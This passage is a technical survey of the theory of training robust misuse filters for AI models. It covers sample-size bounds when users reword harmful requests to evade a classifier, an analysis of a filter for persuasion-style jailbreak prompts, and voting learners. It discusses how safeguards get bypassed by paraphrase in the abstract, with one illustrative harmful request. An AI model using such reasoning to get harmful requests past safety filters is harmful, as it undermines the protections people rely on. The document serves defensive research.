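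The attacker does the most damage by moving an input towards the boundary by the shortest route, so a halfspace errs on any input that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Once the weights are normalised, the signed distance from an input to the boundary is a linear function of the weights and the threshold. The attacker only changes how large that distance must be, which does not make the class of halfspaces any more able to fit the sample.

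The dimension falls if the attacker can move without limit in some direction. Any halfspace that gives weight to that direction errs on every request, so only the halfspaces that ignore it can still produce different loss patterns. Each independent unlimited direction lowers the dimension by one. In the extreme case, where a user could turn any request into any other, any classifier that gives different verdicts to different requests would err on all of them. Only the two constant classifiers, which give every request the same verdict, would avoid this. The dimension would then be at most 1, and very little data would be enough to find the better of the two.

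The dimension can also rise. Suppose each classifier in a class blocks one particular wording and passes all others. No classifier blocks two wordings, so d = 1. Suppose also that there are n harmless requests and that, for every subset of them, some wording is an allowed rewording of each request in the subset and of none of the others. The classifier that blocks this wording errs on exactly the requests in the subset, so all 2^n loss patterns occur and the adversarial VC dimension is at least n. Cullina and colleagues construct such an arrangement for any n with points on a grid. Each point has 3^n allowed moves, so log₂ k is about 1.6n, which is consistent with the counting bound.

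Guard models are neural networks, not single halfspaces. Qi and Wilder argue that for networks of simple on-off units, the usual bound on the VC dimension, of order W log W for W connections, still holds when there is an attacker. However, their proof treats the attack on each first-layer unit separately. A real attacker submits one wording, which all the units receive, so the network's output depends on which combinations of units a single change can flip. The proof does not count those combinations, so the claim is best treated as unproven.

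### When users reword only to get through

Unlike the attacker in robust error, nearly everyone who sends a request through a misuse filter wants the verdict "harmless" and has no reason to reword a request that has already passed. Researchers call this situation strategic classification. Their usual example is a loan applicant who opens or closes credit cards to get a better score.

Cohen and colleagues represent the possible moves as a graph. In the application to misuse, each wording is a point, and an arrow runs from x to z if a user with request x could submit z instead. Each point has at most k outgoing arrows, so a request has at most k + 1 wordings including its own. A user whose base wording passes keeps it. A user whose base wording does not pass switches to a neighbour that does, if there is one. The classifier h therefore induces a second classifier, which describes what happens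 after users have responded:

h̄(x) = harmless if h passes x or at least one neighbour of x, and harmful otherwise

The strategic loss is 1 if h̄(x) differs from the correct label and 0 if it does not.

This loss has a drawback for honest users. If the filter blocks a harmless request but passes a rewording of it, the strategic loss is 0, because the user is supposed to reword and get through. Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, propose a loss that also counts an error whenever h blocks x but passes a neighbour, whoever the user is. The three losses differ only on harmless requests:

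| Correct verdict | Base wording | An allowed rewording | Robust loss | Strategic loss | Lechner and Urner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| block | block | pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass | pass | block | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pass | block | pass | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lechner and Urner's loss seems the most sensible of the three for a misuse filter. It excludes wordings that no honest user would try, but still counts the inconvenience of rephrasing an innocent question.

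The counting argument also works for the strategic loss. The verdicts of h on at most m(k + 1) wordings determine h̄ on m requests. Cohen and colleagues use a slightly cruder form of Sauer's lemma to conclude that the induced classifiers have a VC dimension of order at most d log(kd). In the agnostic case, the learner then needs a sample of order (d log(kd) + log(1/δ)) / ε². It needs only the neighbours of the training requests, not the whole graph.

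They also prove that the factor log k is sometimes necessary. A small version of their example has two requests, A and B, with four possible rewordings each, numbered 0 to 3. Four classifiers block both base wordings and nearly all of the rewordings:

| Classifier | Rewordings it passes | Does A get through? | Does B get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | none | no | no |
| h₁ | B1 | no | yes |
| h₂ | A2 | yes | no |
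| h₃ | A3 and B3 | yes | yes |

This class has dimension d = 1 on individual wordings, because A3 and B3 always receive the same verdict and no classifier passes both members of any other pair. When users can reword their requests, however, all four combinations of outcomes occur for A and B, so the induced class has dimension 2, which is log₂ 4. With k rewordings per request, the same construction gives dimension log₂ k, and d separate copies of it give d log₂ k.

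No learner can avoid the factor log k under strategic loss. Each of the four combinations of correct labels for A and B has a classifier with zero strategic loss, so the label of A gives no information about the label of B. This argument depends on harmless users being willing to reword. If A is harmless, a classifier with zero robust loss has to pass every wording of A, including the base wording, and none of the four classifiers does. For robust error, results from 2026 remove this factor by using a different learner, as a later section explains.

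So far the learner has seen base requests, but a deployed filter receives requests after users have reworded them. According to Cohen and colleagues, this makes no difference to the sample size if the learner knows the graph and can collect data before it has to perform well. While the filter passes everything, nobody has a reason to reword, so requests arrive in their base form. A company could get the same effect by recording verdicts without enforcing them, but it would let harmful requests through in the meantime.

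If the learner has to classify from the first request onwards, theorists count its total mistakes and replace d with a related quantity, the Littlestone dimension. A learner that sees the base request before choosing a classifier can keep its mistakes to the order of the Littlestone dimension times log k. Cohen and colleagues show that any learner without randomness can be forced to make a number of mistakes at least k − 1 times the Littlestone dimension if it sees the base request only after users have responded. With 147,350 neighbours, log₂ k is about 17 and k − 1 is 147,349.

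### Users with different motives

Some people will give up after one refusal, while others will spend a weekend on it. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, describe each user by a request x and a number r, the value that the user places on getting it through. Submitting z in place of x costs c(z; x). The user chooses the wording that maximises

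r × 1{h passes z} − c(z; x)

A user with r = 5 will therefore give up as much as 5 for a rewording that passes. A user with r = 0 has no reason to reword, and a user with a negative r wants to be blocked.

The strategic VC dimension is the largest number of pairs (x, r) for which the class can produce every combination of verdicts after users have responded. It replaces d in the agnostic sample size. It equals the adversarial VC dimension if the motivation r can only be one positive number or its negative, but it can be arbitrarily larger if r varies more widely. Sundaram and colleagues construct classes whose strategic VC dimension is any number they choose, even though the ordinary VC dimension is 1 and the adversarial VC dimension is 1 at every fixed level of motivation. This gap is possible because a classifier may stop a casual user and let a determined one through with the same request,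 which allows many more combinations of verdicts.

Halfspaces again have a small strategic VC dimension, at most s + 1 for any bounded range of motives, if a given change to the input takes the same effort from every starting point.

An even stronger result holds for what the literature calls separable costs, where

c(z; x) = max( c₂(z) − c₁(x), 0 )

Here c₂(z) is the effort needed to write wording z, and c₁(x) is an offset that depends on the original request x. A user with positive r gets through if r + c₁(x) is at least the smallest c₂(z) among the wordings that pass. That minimum is all that matters about the classifier, however complicated it is, so it acts as a single cut-off. Sundaram and colleagues show that the strategic VC dimension is then at most 2 for any class, as long as no user is indifferent to the verdict. Paraphrase does not fit this model well, because a passing wording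 about garden moss may take very little effort to write but is no use to someone who wants help with arson.

The training data in this model also include r for every user. A company can log requests, but it has no obvious way to measure how much effort each user would have put into getting one past the classifier.

### When the graph is unknown

All of these bounds require the learner to know which rewordings are available, at least for the training requests. Cohen and colleagues relax this requirement by assuming that the learner has a finite list of candidate graphs, each with at most k neighbours per point, and that one of them is correct. They also assume that a user with several passing neighbours picks one at random.

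During training, the learner responds to each base request with a classifier that blocks that wording and passes everything else. The user moves to a random neighbour, which reveals one arrow of the true graph. At the end, the learner looks for a graph that contains every observed arrow, and a classifier that would have zero strategic loss on the sample if that graph were correct. Among such pairs, it picks the one whose graph gives the training requests the fewest neighbours in total. Without this rule, it might choose a graph with far too many arrows, since extra arrows never conflict with the observations.

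Writing G for the number of candidate graphs, the sample size is of order

( d log(kd) log(1/ε) + (k + log(1/ε)) log G + k log(1/δ) ) / ε

Now k appears outside the logarithm, because each training request reveals only one of up to k neighbours. With 1,000 candidate graphs, k = 147,350 and ε = 1%, the term k log G / ε alone is about 100 million requests. A lower bound shows that log G is unavoidable even when d = 1 and every point has at most one neighbour. If no candidate graph is exactly right, the guarantee is much weaker, because the learner's error may be up to k times that of the best pair of graph and classifier. For example, if k = 100 and the best pair has an error of 0.1%, the guarantee allows the learner an error of up to 10%.

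A developer may prefer to guess one graph and hope that it is close enough. Cohen and colleagues give a simple inequality for this case:

true strategic loss ≤ P[ the guessed neighbours of x are wrong ] + strategic loss under the guessed graph

The first term counts a request as wrong if the guess omits or adds even one neighbour. With paraphrases, this is likely to happen for almost every request, so the bound would be close to 1 and guarantee nothing. Lechner and Urner define a distance between graphs and use it to bound the loss that results from training with the wrong graph. Their bound for an approximate graph applies to their own loss, which also penalises forced rewording.

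### Where counting fails

A bound that contains k needs a single k that holds for every request. If requests can be of any length, no such k may exist, even though each request has only finitely many paraphrases. The example with requests A and B then becomes a counterexample if we combine separate versions of it with 4, 8, 16 and more rewordings, and each classifier passes wordings in only one version. The class still has d = 1, but the induced classifiers can shatter sets of two, three, four and more requests without limit, so their VC dimension is infinite. If all the requests are harmful, the class of robust losses has infinite dimension for the same reason. Lechner and Urner credit Zhang and Conitzer with showing in 2021 that the class of induced classifiers can have infinite dimension when d is finite.

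The guarantees for a class like this depend on the loss. With the strategic loss, no learner has a PAC guarantee for it. With the loss that penalises forced rewording, Lechner and Urner prove that every class with finite d is learnable if the learner may be improper. With robust error, RERM loses its guarantee, but another learner may still have one.

Capping the length of prompts makes k finite again but doesn't necessarily make the bound useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and prompts of 1,000 words, allowing every possible text gives a limit of about 15,600d.

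Even a simple hypothesis class can have infinite dimension. Sundaram and colleagues show this for straight lines in a plane, for which d is only 3. They place n requests very close together and mark 2^n spots on a circle around them, one for each way of labelling the requests. Request i can reach a polygon whose corners are the spots for labellings that let i through. A line that separates one spot from the rest then lets through exactly the requests whose polygons have a corner at that spot. Every labelling has its own spot, so lines can produce all 2^n labellings, for any n.

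When every request could move within the same ball, the dimension for lines in a plane stayed at 3. Both the ball and the polygons allow infinitely many moves, but the polygons have a different shape for each request. The set of possible paraphrases probably also varies by request, because the ways of rewording a request depend on what it asks for.

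## Bounds that use distance between wordings

Distance-based bounds use an encoder that maps a request x to a point u with s coordinates, and the attacker may replace u with any point at most r away. This gives the attacker infinitely many possible moves, but the dimension for halfspaces stays finite, and the bounds rely on this. The classifier must read only the embedding, as it does when a developer trains a small model on top of a frozen encoder. If the developer also retrains the encoder, the distances change during training, and a fixed r no longer corresponds to a fixed set of wordings.

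### The worst move against a linear classifier

Let y be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. A linear classifier with weights w blocks a request when w·u, the weighted sum of its coordinates, is positive. (A threshold other than zero changes nothing below.) The margin is

y(w·u)

It is positive when the verdict is right, and a larger margin means that the score is further from changing sign. If the attacker adds a vector v of length at most r, the margin becomes

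y(w·u) + y(w·v)

The attacker can influence only the second part. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·v can take when v has length at most 1. Stretching v to length r multiplies this value by r, and reversing v changes its sign, so the attacker can always bring the second part down to −r‖w‖*. The worst-case margin is therefore

y(w·u) − r‖w‖*

The size of the deduction depends on which distance the analyst uses. For Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. For ℓ∞ distance, each coordinate can move by up to r independently, so each contributes r times its absolute weight to the deduction. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, or the ℓ1 norm of w.

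Take w = (3, −4), r = 1 and a harmful request with a margin of 6. The Euclidean attacker lowers the margin by 5, to 1, and the classifier still blocks the request. The ℓ∞ attacker lowers it by 7, to −1, and the classifier allows the request.

The deduction is the same for every request, so a developer can compute the robust loss of a linear classifier exactly, without searching for the worst move.

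### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity takes the sizes of the weights and embeddings into account, which the VC dimension ignores. Attach a random sign σᵢ, equally likely to be +1 or −1, to each of n training requests. For a class of functions f, the complexity is

(1/n) × E[ max over f of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

A class that can match almost any pattern of signs scores high, and it could fit accidents in the training sample just as easily. Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity when f is the worst-case loss of a classifier h:

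f(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y)

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, introduced this measure at about the same time as Khim and Loh. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

robust loss ≤ robust training loss + 2 × (adversarial Rademacher complexity) + 3√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

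For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the last term is 4.1%.

Theorists bring in the margin by using a ramp loss, which equals 1 when the margin is zero or negative and falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin θ. The ramp loss is never below the 0-or-1 loss, so a bound on it also bounds robust error. Because the ramp falls at a rate of 1/θ, the complexity of the losses is at most 1/θ times the complexity of the worst-case margins.

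For linear classifiers and an ℓ∞ attacker, Yin and colleagues prove that the worst-case margins have complexity at most

(complexity without an attacker) + rW s^(1/q) / √n

Here W is an upper limit on the ℓp norm of the weights, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. If p = 2, the usual Euclidean choice, the dimension enters as √s. If p = 1, q is infinite and s^(1/q) equals 1, so the dimension drops out. A lower bound of the same form shows that the dependence on dimension is unavoidable for every p above 1.

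The extra term arises because the deduction r‖w‖* differs between classifiers, even though it is the same for every request. The average of n random signs is typically about 1/√n from zero. When this average is negative, a classifier can fit the signs better just by having a large deduction. A weight vector of Euclidean length W has an ℓ1 norm of up to W√s, with the maximum occurring when the weight is spread evenly over all the coordinates.

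With 768 coordinates, a common size for text embeddings, and 10,000 examples, the extra term is 0.277rW under a Euclidean limit on the weights and 0.01rW under an ℓ1 limit. But the two limits allow different classifiers at the same W. An evenly spread weight vector of Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 27.7, so a developer who needs that classifier must set W to 27.7 under the ℓ1 limit. The term is then 0.277r, the same as under the Euclidean limit with W = 1. The ℓ1 limit helps only when a few coordinates are enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

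Suppose there are n = 10,000 training requests, the embeddings have length 1, W = 1 in Euclidean length, r = 0.01 and θ = 0.1. Without an attacker the complexity is at most 1/√n, or 0.01, and the attacker adds about 0.0028. Multiplying the sum by 2/θ gives 25.5%, and the confidence term brings the total to about 30%. So even if a classifier has zero robust loss on the training requests, the bound only limits its robust error on new requests to about 30%. Every term shrinks like 1/√n, so lowering the bound to 3% takes a million training requests.

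In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020), the attacker's move may have any ℓa norm. The extra term is then at most

( rW / 2√n ) × max( s^(1 − 1/a − 1/p), 1 )

The extra term does not depend on the dimension when 1/a + 1/p is at least 1. This includes the most natural case for embeddings, where the move and the weights are both limited in Euclidean norm. In that case, the extra term is 0.005rW for 10,000 examples.

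However, a Euclidean ball of radius r is much smaller than an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, whose corners lie r√s from the centre when there are s coordinates. With 768 coordinates, the Euclidean radius has to be 27.7 times larger to cover those corners, so the bound again depends on the dimension through r.

### Deeper networks

No simple formula gives the input change that most increases the loss of a network with hidden layers. Yin and colleagues therefore replaced the worst-case loss with a surrogate that is easier to compute and never smaller. Their bound for networks with one hidden layer limits the gap in surrogate loss between the training sample and new requests.

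A bound on the surrogate's generalisation gap limits robust error only through the surrogate's training loss. If robust training error is 2%, the surrogate's training loss is 40%, and the surrogate's gap is at most 3 percentage points, then robust error on new requests is at most 43%. The generalisation gap in robust error could therefore be as large as 41 points. A surrogate that only approximates the worst loss can fall below it, and then a bound on the surrogate does not limit robust error.

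Awasthi and colleagues directly bound the worst-case loss of networks with one hidden layer, without using a surrogate. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) extend this to any number of layers and claim the first such bound. These bounds are difficult to prove because the usual proofs compare networks on the same inputs, but each network has its own worst wording.

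They solve this by comparing two networks on only one of the two worst wordings. Suppose network 1 has a worst loss of 0.9, on wording A, and network 2 has a worst loss of 0.6, on wording B. Network 2's loss on A cannot exceed 0.6, because B is its worst wording. The two networks' losses on A therefore differ by at least 0.3, the difference between their worst losses. So two networks with similar losses on every wording also have similar worst-case losses, and a proof can work with ordinary losses.

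For a network with l layers of width at most H, Xiao and colleagues obtain a bound of order

(B + r) × H × √(l log l) × M₁M₂…M_l / √n

where B is the greatest length of a training embedding and M_j limits the size of the weights in layer j. Their lower bound contains neither H nor l, so it is unknown how much of that dependence is real.

The step of the proof that compares two networks works as well for a finite list of paraphrases as for a ball. The rest of the proof uses the ball only to ensure that no reworded embedding is longer than B + r. The bound therefore appears to hold for any list of paraphrases whose embeddings are no longer than that, although Xiao and colleagues do not state it for text. If an encoder gives every embedding length 1, the bound does not depend on which rewordings are allowed. Like the counting bounds, it limits only the generalisation gap.

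The numbers are far too large to be useful, though. With 768 inputs, one hidden layer of 768 units, 10,000 examples, a loss of slope 1, and both weight limits and all embedding lengths set to 1, the full formula gives a complexity of about 247, which guarantees nothing because losses cannot exceed 1. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for image classifiers and say that tightening such bounds is an open problem even without an attacker.

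They still use the formula to look for causes of poor robustness. In one experiment, an adversarially trained image network had a robust error of 0.02% on its training images and 58.92% on new images. On unaltered images, the gap between its training error and its error on new images was 26.34 points, compared with 10.45 for an ordinarily trained network. Across 88 models, adversarial training consistently produced larger weights relative to the margin, which agrees with the formula. Stronger penalties on large weights narrowed the gap but made it harder to fit the training data, and the strongest penalty made training fail completely.

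### Covering numbers and tolerant learning

Xiao and colleagues' proof uses a covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. They cover the set of possible weights, so that a finite list of networks can represent all of them. The set of wordings U(x) can be covered in the same way. If wordings in the same small ball are close enough to be treated as one, the attacker effectively has only as many choices as there are balls in the cover.

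The doubling dimension describes how fast that number grows. A space has doubling dimension t if 2^t balls of radius r/2 are enough to cover any ball of radius r. On a line, two half-length intervals cover an interval, so t = 1. Covering a disc takes seven discs of half its radius, so t is about 2.8 for a plane. For a Euclidean space with s coordinates, t is of order s.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023), the learner benefits from this because the theorem compares it with a weaker rival. For a tolerance γ, the guarantee is

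robust error at radius r ≤ lowest robust error in the class at radius (1 + γ)r, plus ε

The motivation is that analysts rarely have a precise reason to choose one radius over a slightly larger one. For rewordings, it would be hard to justify choosing r = 0.30 over r = 0.33.

One of their two algorithms resembles a common practice called "perturb and smooth". The algorithm replaces each training embedding with a random point within (1 + γ)r of it and trains an ordinary classifier on the results. For each new request, it returns the classifier's majority verdict over points within γr of the request's embedding.

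This works because the small ball around any reworded request z within distance r of the original lies entirely inside the large ball around the original. In Euclidean space, the small ball fills a fraction (1 + 1/γ)^(−s) of the large ball's volume. If the proportion of the large ball on which the trained classifier errs is less than a third of that fraction, the classifier errs on less than a third of the small ball, even if all its mistakes fall there. The majority verdict on z is therefore right.

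But the trained classifier has to be extraordinarily accurate. The sample size is of order

(1 + 1/γ)^s × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε

and the proof also assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error at the larger radius.

The second algorithm builds a majority vote of many classifiers, each of which it can reconstruct from a small number of training requests. The vote's error falls exponentially as the number of voters grows, so the algorithm reaches the required accuracy with a number of voters roughly proportional to s. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sample size is of order

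( d × t × log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

in the realizable case, with ε² in place of ε in the agnostic case. This resembles the counting bound, d log k, with k replaced by roughly the number of small balls in a cover of the large one.

The next table applies both formulas to 768 coordinates, taking t = 768 and ignoring constants. The last column again uses d = 100 and ε = 1%, which gives 10,000 requests when there is no attacker.

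| Tolerance γ | Factor for perturb and smooth | Factor for the voting algorithm | Requests for the voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10²³¹ | 532 | 5.3 million |
| 10% | 10⁸⁰⁰ | 1,842 | 18 million |
| 1% | 10¹⁵³⁹ | 3,544 | 35 million |

Perturb and smooth requires some tolerance. In an example from Ashtiani and colleagues, two requests with opposite labels are at −1 and +1 on a line, and an attacker can move either by any distance less than 1. Only a cut-off at exactly 0 classifies every moved request correctly, and random points from the two intervals the attacker can reach almost never determine that cut-off.

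The example also shows how tolerance weakens the guarantee. If the radius grows by 10%, the two intervals overlap, and every cut-off misclassifies at least one of the requests. The best robust error at the larger radius is then 50%, so the guarantee would allow the learner an error of about 50% at the original radius, even though a perfect classifier exists there. This could matter for misuse classifiers, because harmful and harmless requests on the same topic often lie close together. A 2026 result uses another learner, which the next section explains, to obtain a sample size that does not depend on the dimension of the space.

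### A published bound for a safety filter

*Beyond Mere Token Analysis* (Kaul, Saibewar and Babar, 2025) presents a filter for harmful prompts and a generalisation bound for it. The paper focuses mainly on prompts that use persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, to make a harmful request look acceptable.

The filter turns each prompt into a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join more than two points. The points are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words). Some edges join tokens that are next to each other in the text, and others join tokens with similar embeddings. The distance between two tokens is the length of the shortest chain of overlapping edges that connects them.

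The distance between two prompts depends on how much these internal distances must change when one prompt is mapped onto the other. This is a version of the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which can compare prompts of different lengths. The filter estimates this distance and feeds it to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with as wide a margin as possible.

The machine treats two prompts at distance D as having a similarity of e^(−βD²), where β is a setting. In the space in which it draws its boundary, their squared distance is 2 − 2e^(−βD²). Let ρ be the radius of a ball that contains all the training prompts. No two of them are more than 2ρ apart, so the squared distance is at most 2 − 2e^(−4βρ²). Kaul and colleagues combine this with a standard result for support vector machines to get

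error ≤ C × ( 2 − 2e^(−4βρ²) ) / ( μ²n )

where μ is the margin, n is the number of training prompts and C is an unspecified constant. The error is the leave-one-out error, the average error on a single prompt when the filter trains on all the others. The standard result also needs the similarity to behave like an inner product. This is always true of the formula with Euclidean distance, but not with every kind of distance.

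The numerator never exceeds 2, so the margin and the sample size matter most. With 560 training prompts and C = 1, the bound is at most 36% for a margin of 0.1 and 1.4% for a margin of 0.5.

This formula cannot be a bound on robust error, because nothing in it represents rewording. The radius ρ describes how widely the training prompts are spread, not how far an attacker can move a prompt. The formula also has no maximum over U(x), because the leave-one-out error tests each prompt exactly as it appears in the data. If an attacker could replace any prompt with any other, every filter that gives both verdicts would have a robust error of 100%, but ρ, β, μ and n would not change, so the bound would not change either.

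A robust version may be possible. If a rewording moves a prompt by at most r in this distance, it moves the prompt by at most √(2 − 2e^(−βr²)) in the space where the machine draws its boundary. The score can then change by at most that amount times the norm of the weights, much as for a linear classifier. But we would still need to establish how far paraphrases move a prompt. Kaul and colleagues expect their distance to handle simple rephrasing, but they describe it as sensitive to rare and unusual words, which a paraphrase can easily introduce.

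Their experiments provide more evidence about unfamiliar prompts than the bound does. The main dataset contains 350 persuasive prompts, which they made from simple harmful requests with the help of a language model, and 350 benign prompts. The filter trained on 80% of the data and classified 91.23% of the rest correctly. Kaul and colleagues then left out one of eight kinds of persuasion at a time and tested the filter on it:

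| Kind of persuasion left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Framing | 95.2% |
| Authority endorsement | 92.38% |
| Logical appeal | 88.78% |
| Loyalty appeal | 86.32% |
| Positive emotional appeal | 86.15% |
| Priming | 84.34% |
| Misrepresentation | 79.21% |
| Non-expert testimonial | 77.63% |

The average accuracy is 86.3%, about five points below that on the random split. Each kind has only about 44 persuasive prompts on average, so the individual figures are rough. The test is still informative because it measures the filter's accuracy on a style of prompt it has not seen, a change of distribution that the bound does not cover. But the prompts were fixed, and nobody searched for the wording of each one that the filter was most likely to let through, so the accuracies do not estimate robust error either.

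### Distance in the embedding and difference in meaning

The bounds for balls apply to paraphrases only to the extent that embedding distance tracks meaning. For example, an encoder might place the harmful request "How do I set a fire so that it looks accidental?" 0.4 from the harmless "How do I tell whether a fire was accidental?" and 0.6 from a true paraphrase. Any ball around the harmful request that is large enough to include the paraphrase then also includes the harmless request.

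Overlap causes the same problem here as with the hotel requests. If two requests with opposite labels are 0.4 apart, balls of radius 0.2 around them meet at the midpoint, so every classifier has a robust loss of 1 on at least one of the two, even if no text has the midpoint as its embedding. Robust error measured over balls can therefore be too high.

It can also be too low. For any classifier,

P[ h errs on some true paraphrase ] ≤ P[ h errs somewhere in the ball ] + P[ h errs on a true paraphrase outside the ball ]

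The theorems limit only the first term on the right. If that term is at most 5%, but for 20% of requests the classifier mislabels some paraphrase outside the ball, the true robust error can be as high as 25%. A larger training sample can lower the 5% but does not necessarily change the 20%.

Tolerance does not fill this gap either. The larger radius, (1 + γ)r, appears only in the error of the rival classifier, while the learner's own guarantee covers only paraphrases within r. A developer who wants protection against paraphrases slightly further away has to start with a larger r, which makes the balls around harmful and harmless requests more likely to overlap.

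## Why adversarial training can fail and voting can succeed

Adversarial training approximates RERM, and the counting bounds justify RERM as long as log k is small compared with the number of training requests. Without that condition, RERM can fail no matter how much training data it has, even for a class with d = 1. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) and showed that a vote of several classifiers can succeed where every single classifier fails. Two preprints from August and September 2026 describe much simpler voting methods that need about as many training requests as learning without an attacker.

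### A class that defeats every proper learner

A small version of the 2019 example has six harmful requests, A to F, and 15 classifiers, one for each pair of requests. The classifier for the pair AB blocks everything except one wording of A and one wording of B, and the other 14 follow the same pattern. Each classifier therefore fails on exactly two requests, and no two classifiers let the same wording through.

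This class has d = 1. If one classifier lets two wordings through, every other classifier blocks both, so the two always receive the same verdict. If different classifiers let the two wordings through, no classifier lets both through.

Now suppose that traffic consists of four of the six requests, all equally likely. The classifier for the two missing requests has zero robust error. Suppose the learner sees A and B in training. It can rule out the nine classifiers that fail on A or B. The remaining six, for the pairs among C, D, E and F, all have zero robust error on the sample, so RERM can return any of them. Two of C, D, E and F occur in traffic, but the learner cannot tell which two from the sample. Whichever classifier it picks, the robust error is 0 with probability 1/6, 25% with probability 4/6 and 50% with probability 1/6, which averages to 25%.

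The general version has 3n requests, of which 2n occur in traffic, and each classifier fails on n. For any proper learner that sees n requests, some choice of traffic makes its robust error exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To cover all sample sizes, Montasser and colleagues merge the versions for every n into one class, in which the classifiers from one version fail on all the requests from the others. The merged class still has d = 1, but no amount of data can guarantee that a proper learner will have low robust error.

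The example needs an enormous number of rewordings, because each request must have a separate wording for every classifier that fails on it. The 20-word request with up to three synonym swaps had 147,351 wordings, which is enough for this construction to defeat a learner with 7 training requests but not one with 8. Defeating a learner with 1,000 training requests takes about 10⁸²⁷ wordings per request. A 1,000-word prompt with unlimited swaps has about 10⁷⁷⁸, so long prompts come close to having enough.

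The number alone does not make RERM fail. The classifiers must also fail on separate wordings in the way described, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any practically interesting class of neural networks does. Adversarially trained networks often have a far higher robust error on new inputs than on training inputs, as the image network described earlier did. The theorem may explain this gap, but there could be other causes.

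### Voting in the 2019 result

In the six-request example, a majority vote of any three classifiers blocks every wording, because no wording gets past more than one of them. The vote has zero robust error even though each of its members fails on two requests. Only an improper learner can output this vote, since no classifier in the class blocks every wording. To get past a vote, an attacker needs a single wording that fools at least half the voters rather than just one classifier.

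Montasser and colleagues turn this idea into a learner for any class with finite d. The learner runs RERM on every small group of training requests, with a group size proportional to d, and pools the resulting classifiers. It then takes all allowed wordings of the training requests and merges two wordings whenever each classifier in the pool gives both the same verdict. This leaves a finite list even if U(x) is infinite.

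Boosting then builds a vote one classifier at a time. The learner puts weights on the listed wordings. In each round, it adds a classifier from the pool whose weighted error is below one third, then shifts weight towards the wordings that this classifier got wrong. By the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on any wording of any training request.

The final step shrinks the vote to on the order of d* classifiers, where d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of block and pass verdicts is produced by some wording. When d* is small, a small random sample of the classifiers in a large vote closely reproduces the vote's results on all wordings at once.

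Each voter depends on about d training requests, so about d × d* requests are enough to reconstruct the whole vote. If a vote depends on so few requests and is right on all the rest, it is unlikely to have fitted them by accident. In the realizable case, the resulting sample size is of order

( d·d* · log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ) ) / ε

The agnostic case has ε² in place of ε and more logarithmic factors.

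For linear classifiers, d* is of order d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. With that value and ε = 1%, the formula gives about 30 million requests, ignoring constants and the δ term, compared with 1,000 without an attacker. The learner also needs about n^d calls to RERM, which is 10³⁰ for d = 10 and n = 1,000 training requests. Montasser and colleagues did not claim the method was practical, and they asked whether a different learner or a better analysis could make the sample size proportional to d.

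### Bagging

In August 2026, Montasser showed that it can be. His learner uses bagging, a technique from 1996 that trains each voter on a random resample of the data. For each voter, the learner picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t requests with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. The output is the majority vote of a number of voters of order d* + log(1/δ). In the realizable case, with probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most of order

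(d + log(1/δ)) / n

The bound does not include the number of rewordings, so it lacks the log k factor found in the counting bounds. For balls in embedding space, it also does not include the dimension of the space or a tolerance.

The main step of the proof reduces the problem to ordinary learning. Suppose someone chooses one allowed rewording for every possible request in advance. A classifier that RERM returns is right on all the rewordings of its training requests, including the chosen ones, so it behaves like an ordinary ERM classifier trained on the chosen rewordings instead of the original requests. Choosing one rewording per request does not raise the VC dimension above d, so the ordinary theory applies. For most new requests, only a small share of the classifiers trained on different samples will get the chosen rewording wrong.

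This holds however the rewordings are chosen, including when the attacker picks the wording of each request that fools the largest share of classifiers, which is the best attack against a vote. The argument requires all classifiers to face the same wording of a request. In the six-request example, every individual classifier failed because the attacker could choose a different wording for each one.

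For the agnostic case, Montasser uses bagging as one component of a boosting algorithm. The excess over the best robust error in the class is then of order

√( (d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n )

which has an extra factor of log² n compared with ordinary learning.

### Keeping each request with probability one half

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed that factor in September. They call their method binomial bagging. Each voter is the result of running RERM on a random part of the sample, which keeps each training request with probability 1/2. The exact version includes a voter for every one of the 2ⁿ subsets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error of the final classifier is at most

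b + C · ( √( b(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where b is now the lowest robust error in the class. This is the same formula as the optimal bound for ordinary error, so the sample sizes are again of order d/ε in the realizable case and d/ε² in the agnostic case. No learner can improve on these rates for every rewording map, because ordinary learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x.

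In this sense, robustness requires at most a constant factor more training data. But the theorem only compares the learner with b, and b may be much higher with an attacker than without one.

A plain majority vote can be too inaccurate in the agnostic case. The vote errs when at least half its members err, so its error can be up to twice their average. This doesn't matter when the average shrinks to zero, but with b = 10% the robust error could be 20%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore use the share of voters that block a wording as a score. They average this score over votes trained on different initial stretches of the sample, then choose the cut-off using about a third of the data, which they hold out from training.

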